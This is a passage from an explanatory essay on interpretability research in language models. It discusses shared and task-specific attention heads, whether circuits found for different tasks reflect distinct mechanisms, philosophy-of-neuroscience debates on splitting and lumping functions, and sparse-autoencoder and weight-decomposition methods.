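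Mohapatra and Bassett report that this pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance, meaning how much each site mattered to the answer. The comparison is less informative than it sounds because the running list accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance measure, which left the pattern of importance little room to change. When they compared only the three heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

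A further experiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, is more convincing. The researchers numbered the facts and asked about either fact 1 or fact 2. They calculated the average difference between the model's early internal states under the two questions, then added this difference while the model was reading a prompt that asked about fact 1. Both models answered as if the question were about fact 2, although its wording had not changed. Across switches in both directions, the models switched to the other fact's answer in all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the same answer in all 512 where it should have stayed the same. Random changes of a similar kind altered none of the answers.

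The second and third heads also switched. The researchers changed one fact at a time and measured how much each head's output moved. In Gemma, the share of the response due to fact 2 rose by 78.9 percentage points in the second head and 97.1 in the third. In Qwen, it rose by 68.7 and 91.8. The heads' influence on later parts also shifted most of the way to its usual pattern for questions about fact 2.

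Someone who held the atomist view of the crab's LPG neuron might say that each late head still has a single role, which is to carry the status of whichever fact the model needs, and that the switch changes only its input. This seems to fit the response to the facts rather well. It fits less well with a result from versions of the two models that were given extra training on such tasks. The models had to judge whether two links were both present, and the researchers made exactly the same change to the second head each time. The third head's average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the other link was present, so that the answer depended on the first. The effect of the second head's output therefore depends on what the rest of the network holds, as the effect of h1 on readout C depends on h2.

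When the researchers restored either head's original output after the switch, they undid less than 2% of the shift in the answer, so these findings don't show that the two heads are central to answering the question. Most of the computation must happen elsewhere, or in many heads together.

### A common core beneath 19 relations

The other recent study started from heads that had seemed specific to particular tasks. Given "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a language model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo" than it would be without the first sentence. In 2025, Niu and colleagues found heads whose removal reduces this unwanted copying, and concluded that these heads were largely specific to one relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

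In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) looked for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 kinds of relation, grouped into four families. One family covered properties such as colour and shape, and another covered parts and wholes. They selected 80 of the model's 1,024 heads for each relation, and another set of 80 by searching on a mixture of all the relations.

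To compare these sets, they measured how far removing the heads restored the right answer's lead over the wrong one. A score of 1 means the lead returned to what it was without the distracting sentence, and a higher score means it grew larger than that. The heads from the mixed search averaged 1.464, slightly more than the 1.404 for heads found on the relation being tested. Heads that rarely appeared in the searches for single relations scored 0.082.

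Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search appeared in at least one of the searches on single relations, but about 63 would have appeared if each of those 19 searches had picked 80 heads at random. The average overlap is better evidence, because the set for a single relation shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, when chance would produce only about 6.

Heads found for one relation still worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same family, and worst on relations from other families. Zheng and Shi therefore describe each set as a mixture of a common core, some heads suited to the family, and some suited to the particular relation. Removing the common heads did less harm to the model's ordinary ability to complete such sentences than removing the relation-specific sets did. Their main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

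The advantage of the common heads depends on how many heads are in each set. With only 20, the relation-specific heads did better, scoring 0.301 against 0.207 for the common heads. When the researchers excluded all 80 common heads and took the next best 80 for each family, removing these still gave a score of 0.959, almost a full recovery. The common heads are therefore a useful target for reducing the copying in general, but other heads also sustain it.

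These results concern either 19 functions or one function with 19 kinds of prompt, depending on how one counts tasks. Either way, the searches on single relations made the heads look more specialised than they are. A head can be the best one to remove for capitals without being specific to capitals, just as a transistor can be necessary for Donkey Kong without being specific to the game.

### General-purpose parts or coarse units

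Two circuits may overlap because both tasks rely on the same general-purpose component, or because the component is so large that it contains separate neurons for each task. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 9,216 neurons. If the model used half of them for addition and the other half for science questions, both circuits would include the whole block, and removing it would impair performance on both tasks.

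Some heads seem to be general-purpose. Li and Subramani found 17 parts of Llama-3.2-3B that were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further. Of the three heads, one attended mostly to the start-of-text marker and the other two attended to words relevant to the task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads" that recur across tasks, typically in the first or second layer. Removing them often makes a model produce repetitive or degenerate text, whereas removing heads tied to one task tends to produce wrong answers. These universal heads seem more like the chip's instruction-fetching circuitry, which every program relies on, than like its adder, which performs one operation.

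The results with neurons suggest that different tasks use the same MLP block in different ways. If they used it in the same way, they should rely on many of the same neurons, but Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between most pairs of tasks. This is not conclusive, because their circuits include only neurons that recur in at least half of a task's examples. They would miss neurons that serve many tasks but recur in fewer than half of each task's examples.

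A larger study also found specialised neurons, but related tasks shared more of them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, following the brain networks that support these abilities in people. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1% of neurons. These sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

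Tasks in one domain often have similar wording, so the neurons could be responding to the vocabulary. Han and colleagues found that the grouping persisted when they controlled for similarity in meaning between prompts. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not for the three kinds of reasoning. So at least some of the neurons that related tasks share are probably involved in reasoning, not just recognising the topic.

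Both explanations of overlap can therefore be right about the same model. Addition and science questions may overlap mostly because a whole block is treated as one unit, while two arithmetic tasks may overlap because some neurons serve both. But the finest units aren't automatically the right ones. A list of neurons that covers 4% of what the model uses on an example leaves out most of the mechanism, even if removing those neurons damages only the intended task.

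To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to find out what a shared part does in each task. Two tasks may share parts only because both require a "yes" or "no" answer, a possibility that *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does not rule out for its own comparison. Researchers could test this by changing the form of the answer in one task and seeing whether the overlap disappears. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that even a head used in two tasks often produces different outputs for each. Such a head could have one general role that gives different results for different inputs, or several roles. Researchers can test this by working out a rule for the head's output from some tasks and using it to predict what the head will do in others.

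## When two tasks count as the same function

The heads that Zheng and Shi studied serve either one function or 19, depending on whether a wrong capital and a wrong colour count as the same kind of mistake. Anyone who identifies components by their function has to settle questions like this. A researcher who treats two functions as one may produce a list of components that describes neither. Splitting one function in two may lead the researcher to mistake a shared mechanism for two specialised ones.

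### Protocols and phenomena

Neuroscientists have to turn a broad idea like memory into a protocol, a procedure for an experiment. Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, compares two protocols for social recognition memory in mice, the ability to recognise an individual met before. In one, Kogan and colleagues put a young mouse in an adult's cage for two minutes, brought it back a day later for another two, and timed how long the adult spent investigating it. Normal adults investigated less the second time, but mutants with too little CREB, a protein that helps to switch genes on, investigated as much as before.

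Richter and colleagues allowed four minutes for each meeting, and at the second meeting they put in the familiar mouse together with a new one. An adult that had only lost interest in visitors would sniff less in the first protocol, but to pass Richter's protocol it has to sniff the familiar mouse less than the new one. Yet both groups called what they measured social recognition memory.

Sullivan argues that similar results may come from different mechanisms, because what a mechanism does depends on what triggers it. Other researchers had found that the strength and frequency of the signals reaching neurons in the hippocampus affect which molecular pathway activates an enzyme called ERK. Laboratories that study ERK's role in long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that may underlie memory, stimulate the tissue in very different ways. One delivered 600 pulses over about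 20 minutes, and another delivered 120 in about a minute. Sullivan thinks it "quite likely" that different protocols will reveal different mechanisms, possibly for different phenomena.

This is a problem for Craver's view that laboratories jointly fill in the explanation of a phenomenon, like people adding tiles to a mosaic. A finding about one phenomenon can't fill a gap in the explanation of another.

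Sullivan's examples show that researchers need evidence that two protocols produce the same phenomenon, but they don't show that the phenomena are different. No two runs of an experiment are exactly alike, so if every change in procedure created a new phenomenon, nobody could repeat a result. Only some changes matter, and an obvious way to tell which ones is to look at the mechanisms.

### Splitting and lumping

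One might therefore split a function in two after finding that two mechanisms produce it, and lump two functions together after finding that they share a mechanism. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, examines the case for splitting. The standard example is the patient H. M. After surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides to treat epilepsy, he could no longer retain new facts and events (declarative memory) but could still learn skills (procedural memory). Neuroscientists concluded that declarative and procedural memory have different mechanisms, and that memory is therefore not a single kind of thing.

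The argument assumes that if damage can disrupt two abilities independently, they have different mechanisms. The faults in the chip's adder show that this isn't always true, and Craver notes David Plaut's argument that one can disrupt categories of memory independently even when they share a neural network. The other reasons for dividing memory into two kinds are stronger. Researchers had distinguished procedural from declarative memory before they studied H. M. People acquire procedural memories by doing things and declarative ones by encountering facts or living through events, and they use the two differently. Even sea slugs have forms of procedural memory.

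Two tasks don't count as different functions just because separate mechanisms perform them. One kidney can fail while the other keeps working, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of filtering. Craver therefore also requires some difference in what triggers the two activities, what they contribute to, or how they arose.

The rule also applies only to activities, not to things. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued that the unified self is an illusion, partly because surrounding a disc with larger or smaller circles changes how big it looks but not how wide people open their fingers to pick it up. Seeing and reaching evidently have different mechanisms. Craver replies that a self, like a frog, is a thing that performs many activities, and nobody concludes that frogs aren't real after learning that many mechanisms work inside them.

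Craver leaves open whether several functions should count as one when we find that they share a mechanism, and mentions rusting, burning and breathing as examples. A chemist can treat all three as oxidation, but a firefighter and a doctor have good reasons to distinguish them.

Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that even deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type, or where one ends and another begins, always depends partly on convention. Suppose both kinds of memory depend on changes in the strength of synapses. A chemist looking for a drug that acts on synapses would then count one type of mechanism, while a surgeon deciding whether to remove the hippocampus would count two.

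### Whether the reasoning is circular

Researchers identify a mechanism by the function it explains, then use the mechanism to correct their idea of the function. This looks circular. If "remembering" alone determined what belonged to the mechanism, everything that helps people remember would be part of one mechanism by definition, and nobody could have discovered that there were two.

In practice, researchers compare narrower behaviours, such as recalling an event and improving at a skill, to see whether they depend on the same things. They can do the same for two different skills, and stop when further divisions no longer reveal a difference in mechanism that matters for their purposes. Human interests help determine where they stop, as Craver says, but not what they find at each step.

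The circularity is therefore harmless as long as evidence about the mechanism can conflict with the grouping researchers started from. The usual way of finding circuits in language models can never produce such a conflict, because it returns exactly one mechanism for every function it is given.

### One circuit for two tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks: addition, and a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. The researchers looked for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using prompts from one task, from the other, or from both in equal numbers, and kept the top 5% of connections each time. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every connection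 corrupted.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks hardly work on each other's prompts, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found on the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who treated the mixture as a single task would have seen a high score and no sign that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

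### Variants of a task

The same thing could happen by accident if a model handles some examples of an ordinary task differently from others. To look for such cases, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The Mary and John sentences, for instance, could have three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant if it scored worse than that variant's own circuit by more than chance differences among the test prompts would explain.

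The table shows results for 136 pairs of variants, counting a pair once for each of the three models in which it was tested.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

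Most of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. The cases where a circuit worked in only one direction are also ambiguous. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. This would happen if the longer sum uses everything the shorter one does and something more, which would hardly make them unrelated functions. The best evidence for different mechanisms is the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant.

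### Grouping examples without labels

Dividing a task into variants still relies on the researchers to guess which differences matter. They therefore also tried to let the model's own activity sort the examples, as follows:

1. For each example, estimate how much every connection in the model contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only which connections are in it.
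3. Compress this record, which covers between about ten thousand and a million connections, into 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between examples.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers, and find a circuit for each group.

The algorithm receives no information about which task an example came from. When the researchers ran it on GPT-2 with a mixture of Mary and John sentences and repeated sequences, it formed seven groups, none of which contained examples of both tasks. Each group's circuit scored well on its own task and close to zero on nearly all examples of the other. When they instead split the examples at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

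The method was less successful within a single task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, it mostly separated the variants, but the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four. Random splits also showed some specialisation of this kind in two pairs. For the other pairs, the method's groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones.

The researchers also had to set the number of groups to the number of variants in these tests, because the automatic criterion produced too many groups. The method removes the assumption that all the examples belong together, and the algorithm gets no task labels. But the researchers chose a right answer and a corrupted prompt for every example, so each example's score still depends on the function to be explained.

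### Different circuits that do the same thing

A second study from 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model read five words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target word next. All the words in a prompt came from the same one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training text. The researchers matched the bands for word length and added a fifth condition with words from all four.

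They took three fresh samples of prompts for each condition and looked for circuits in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their method removes connections one by one as long as the output hardly changes.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for different bands typically shared 37% of the connections found in either, while two circuits for the *same* band shared 39%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and a researcher who had extracted one circuit per band would probably have mistaken ordinary variation between extractions for specialisation.

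The researchers then tested whether the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits were actually specialised for it. They started from a core of connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy rose on each condition's prompts. Transfer efficiency compares the gains:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the connections' own condition.

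A value of 1 means that the added connections help equally in every condition, and 0 means that they help only in the condition where the researchers found them. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 in that condition and by 0.733 in the others, for an efficiency of 0.97. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 on this task and from 0.94 to 0.99 on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject.

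Copying also passed a more direct test. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt with its state from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

High transfer would mean little if the method could never detect a difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicates which to use. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and looks up the answer in a table memorised during training.

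Six models learned both rules and passed a separate check. Disabling the attention heads in their later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks there did the opposite. The table compares the averages for these six with the results for copying in the largest Pythia model.

| Measure | Copying rare and common words | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
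| Overlap between circuits for the same condition | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between circuits for different conditions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.97 | −0.056 |

The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other and, on average, did very slight harm. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them. It is less certain whether the method would detect two that developed in a large model without anyone planning them.

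### A different mechanism or a different sample

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the steps of the task, but adding a third person or asking about the eighth box may well require different steps. The studies agree on the one kind of task they share, continuing a repeated sequence, since all nine pairs of variants in the first study transferred in both directions.

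The two studies also measure transfer differently. The first tests whole circuits, while the second mainly tests what the distinctive connections add to a common core. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whole circuits in their largest model, those found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but those found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The first study might well have counted this as one-way transfer, although the other tests suggest a single mechanism. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, which may explain the difference in accuracy. That explanation doesn't apply directly to the first study, where all the circuits were the same size. Even so, many of its 86 one-way cases could come from one mechanism that some variants reveal more fully than others.

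The method of finding circuits may matter too. The first study used EAP-IG. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits the same size as their own, those circuits recovered at most about 15% of the accuracy in the four larger models. If the method misses many parts of a circuit, that circuit could fail on a new variant even if the model does the same thing there.

To tell whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms or are two samples of the same one, researchers need to extract several circuits for each condition and test every circuit on every condition. If circuits transfer between conditions about as well as they do between repeated extractions for the same condition, low overlap isn't evidence of different mechanisms. The case for two mechanisms is strong when circuits transfer well between samples of their own condition but fail in both directions across conditions,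 and when each condition's distinctive connections help only on that condition. The first study includes these cross-tests, but it estimates chance variation by resampling the test prompts, not by extracting the circuits again.

The mixed circuit for addition and boxes works on both tasks because the researchers used both to find it. Transfer is informative only if researchers find a circuit using one condition and test it on another that they didn't use to find it. If what they treat as one condition contains two kinds of example, its circuit may transfer widely because it already combines two mechanisms. Grouping the examples first can guard against this, and the transfer test can then show whether the groups differ in more than wording.

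Researchers could run a similar test on the mice by using both protocols on the same strain in one laboratory, blocking one molecule at a time, and checking whether the blocks that abolish recognition in one protocol also abolish it in the other. Agreement across many molecules would be good evidence of the same mechanism in both protocols, but agreement on CREB alone would not, because many forms of memory depend on it.

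Even with a good test, researchers still have to make some decisions themselves. In all five Pythia models, the distinctive connections helped slightly more on their own condition, by about two or three percentage points. This advantage was no longer reliable when the researchers disabled connections in other ways, so it may come from the method. One real difference between the bands was that the models settled on their answer later for rare words (about 78–90% of the way through their layers) than for common ones (61–72%). The cause of this delay is still unknown. A researcher who wants to explain which word a model copies can treat rare and common words as one function, but may have to treat them as two when explaining how early the model settles on that word.

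## The search for one set of parts that serves every function

The mixed circuit for addition and boxes shows how much a list of parts can depend on the prompts a researcher chooses. Some researchers therefore prefer to decompose a network once, using its behaviour on all kinds of data, and only then ask which parts each task uses.

A program already has one set of parts that serves every function, because all its slices are selections from the same lines. If a network had something like lines, its circuits for different tasks would likewise be selections from one list. Heads, blocks and neurons don't seem to be the right units, but there may be others that are.

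There are good reasons to look for one set of parts that serves every function. A network uses the same weights for every input, so we would expect it to reuse a mechanism when several tasks need the same operation. Someone who studied the 6502 chip running many programs, not just Donkey Kong, would see the same transistors doing addition in all of them. A complete list of parts might also help researchers predict what a network will do on untested tasks.

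The approach assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and points out that a network that used all its mechanisms on every input could not be separated into functional units. Such a network would be like the matrix routine that slicing could hardly divide.

### Dictionaries of features

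One version of the programme decomposes activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A single unit may respond to unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has units, and represents each feature with its own combination of units, called a direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations, where x is a list of activations:

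f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation turns x into another list, f, which is usually longer. The entries of f are the latents, and the function σ (sigma) helps to keep most of them at zero. The second equation adds up one direction for each active latent, in proportion to its value, to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

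‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using many latents at once, and λ (lambda) sets its strength. The latents and their directions make up a dictionary, whose size the researcher chooses in advance.

A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It can therefore substitute for one step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point.

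The two objectives used to train sparse autoencoders don't involve a particular task. Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, a unique and complete set of atomic features, which can't be divided further. Earlier results had given some reason to doubt that they do. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

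Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Other latents made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was now counted twice.

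Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Large ones can combine separate units into a single latent, as Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine, with one latent for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so it gets a lower sparsity penalty even though the network does not represent "blue square" as a basic unit.

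To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions from a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into smaller ones for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the large latents are more than sums of these smaller ones, but many can clearly be divided into smaller parts.

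Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and pick whichever suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist. The coloured shapes example suggests that part of the problem is the training objective, which penalizes every active latent but not the size of the dictionary.

### Splitting the weights

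The other version of the programme divides the weights into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that the shortest accurate description of a network is the best. Describing a network neuron by neuron is accurate but needlessly long, so they look for parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input.

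Such parts can span multiple neurons and even multiple layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, a single part could contain everything those weights contribute to storing it. Removing that part should make no difference on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

Their attribution-based method gives each part a value for every weight in the network, and trains all the parts together on three losses:

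- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.
- **Minimality** is the difference between the network's output and the output of a reduced network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, and builds the reduced network from only the top few.
- **Simplicity** is a penalty on the active parts that grows with the number of layers they span and the number of independent directions they use in each.

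Braun and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks where they could say what the parts should be. One network compresses five inputs into two units and then reconstructs them. Few inputs are active at once, and each has its own column of weights, so the natural parts are the five columns. The method found all five, with almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction), but made them about a tenth too short. Training was also fragile, and the researcher had to choose in advance how many parts to keep for each input.

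Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need for that number. Their method divides each weight matrix into parts of the simplest possible kind, each of which reads one direction in the matrix's input and writes one direction in its output. A small network predicts how important each part is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

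m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The full objective is

faithfulness + β₁ × (output error with all layers scaled) + β₂ × (output error with one layer scaled) + β₃ × (sum of gᵖ).

The output errors measure how far the random scaling changes what the network computes. The last term, in which p is a positive constant, pushes each part's importance towards zero. A part's importance should therefore stay high only if the network fails without that part.

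Random scaling also discourages the kind of splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. If the method divided one mechanism into many specialised versions and marked only one as important for each input, the scaling would leave the others partly switched on, and their combined output would be wrong.

For the network with five inputs, the new method recovered the columns with a similarity of 1.000 and almost the right length. A harder test used 50 neurons to compute the same simple nonlinear function for each of 100 inputs. Both methods divided the input weights into 100 parts, one per input. For the output weights, the older method found about 100 parts, while the newer one found a single block that works as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known which result to expect, but they now think the block is right and the older method kept the wrong number of parts. The newer method's parts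 do reproduce the computation more cleanly. However, the decomposition helped decide what the true parts were in this case, so the experiment did not only test whether the method could find them.

### A whole language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This adversarial method scales the unimportant parts at random and also searches for the scaling that does the most damage. It penalises parts that are important on many inputs, to stop unrelated mechanisms from sharing a part. The researchers allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 mattered at any one position in the text.

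Some of these parts span several of the units researchers usually choose for circuits. For example, two of them together make the model attend to the last few words through several attention heads at once. Removing the interaction between these two parts destroys this attention in every head where it was at all strong. A circuit made of whole heads would split this mechanism among several units and mix it with whatever else those heads do.

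The method's capacity does not determine how finely it divides the model. With between half and four times the original capacity, it used 6,500 to 7,000 parts (on a slightly different count), whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they had.

However, a second run from a different random start gave rather different parts. When the researchers matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, the directions the parts read and wrote had an average similarity of about 0.5. Untrained parts scored 0.13, and transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, scored 0.81.

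Parts that are always active together could explain some of the disagreement between runs, because their sum can be divided in many ways without changing what the network does. If so, grouping those parts should make the runs agree, but it raised the similarity of the weights themselves only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully. Still, they doubt that there is one correct decomposition and suggest that there may be "an entire space" of equally good ones.

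The list of parts is also unfinished. Using only the important parts at each position, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. A longer search could find scalings that wrecked the output while changing only supposedly unimportant parts.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, and use activations to choose among them. Their method ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations, and trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's own output. They compared it with the adversarial method on one matrix in each of three larger models. To test the parts from Gemma-2-2B, they showed a language model four passages that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part. The model identified the fifth passage 62% of the time for their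 parts and 20% of the time for the adversarial method's parts (chance is 20%).

Cao and colleagues' method also recovered parts of GPT-2 small that match known steps in the Mary and John circuit, such as detecting the repeated name, although they had not trained it on any description of that circuit. We would hope for this result if task circuits are selections from a general list of parts. But they dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this requirement central to what makes a part genuine.

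### The data as the function

These methods still need a function to explain. The adversarial method is designed to preserve the model's predictions of the next word in a large collection of text called the Pile, so the function is predicting that text to within some tolerance. This function is much broader than adding numbers or naming colours, but it still affects which parts the method finds.

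The network with two units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, shows how. One can divide its four weights by unit, with one part for the weights into h1 and another for those into h2, or by input, with one part for the weights from x1 and another for those from x2. The parts in each division add up to the original weights, and all four parts are equally simple. The table shows how many parts each division needs when the network has to output both units' values.

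| Typical inputs | Example | Divided by unit | Divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number is zero | 3 and 0 | 2 parts | 1 part |
| The numbers are equal or opposite | 3 and 3 | 1 part | 2 parts |
| Any two numbers | 3 and 1 | 2 parts | 2 parts |

In the first row, x2 is zero, so the weights on x2 contribute nothing. In the second, h2 is zero, so the weights into h2 can be removed. A method that minimizes the number of active parts would therefore divide the same weights differently depending on the data. In the last row, neither division would have an advantage, and the method could just as well treat all the weights as one block.

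A defender of the programme can reply that the choice of training data is not arbitrary, because training shaped the weights to predict this text. Predicting it is therefore their selected-effect function, and a decomposition based on it reflects the network's history. This is a good reply when researchers study a model on the data that trained it. It is less helpful if later training gave the model other goals, or if researchers want to explain something that rarely occurs in the data.

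The researcher also decides how much error to accept and how heavily to penalise extra or complicated parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to believe their measures of simplicity are the best ones. In the toy network with 50 neurons, raising the penalty on importance too far split the single output block into about 100 parts. But this is weak evidence that the parts depend on the researcher's choices, because a mathematical error in the method caused the split.

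*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) presents a method that lets the researcher choose a narrower function. The method divides only what the model uses on chosen inputs, and leaves the rest of each matrix as one piece. For CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, it found 1,638 parts in the same four-layer model. These parts cover only the range of activations that CSS produces, so they are not simply a selection from the 10,000 parts for all text.

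Another experiment by Vigouroux and Sharkey supports the universal programme, because taking a model's other behaviour into account made it easier to isolate the parts responsible for one behaviour. Programmers usually follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", and a 12-layer model had learned to do the same. When they decomposed the model on these two prompts alone, the parts reproduced its answers, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on some other text. They then repeated the decomposition with general text included, so that the parts had to interfere with it as little as possible. Some parts were now specific to one of the two answers, and removing them erased that answer with almost no effect elsewhere.

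### For and against one true decomposition

Williams and colleagues object to assuming that there is a "One True Decomposition". They argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one believes in a single correct set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's output may need to divide the model into different parts than one who wants to detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different kinds of research.

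The comparison with levels works well for the base64 latents, since the three narrow ones fit inside the broad one. Someone who believes in one true decomposition can accept this too, just as a map can show both counties and the towns inside them. The Einstein latent is harder to reconcile with that belief because it combines features that also belong to many other people and things, so the latents in the large and small dictionaries overlap without nesting. When two runs of the adversarial method find different parts, those parts aren't at different levels either. Unless better methods make these differences disappear, they are stronger evidence against a unique decomposition than feature splitting is.

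One can also accept the standard that Williams and colleagues propose and still think some decompositions are privileged, because many ways of dividing a network are useless for nearly every purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for each training input, built to give the right output for that input. It would match the network perfectly on those inputs using one part at a time, but it would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about a new input. Like the quarter-neurons of the carving problem, it is a poor decomposition for any task.

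Less extreme decompositions also differ in how well they work under new conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders to preserve the model's final output when each received the original model's activations. In that condition, the best raised the prediction error by only 0.18. But when errors from earlier layers could reach later ones, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5. The adversarial method's parts did worse than the best transcoders in the first condition, but they raised the error by only 0.32 to 0.42 across all the conditions tested. A researcher who cares only about the first condition might choose the transcoders, but the adversarial method's parts are a better basis for a general account.

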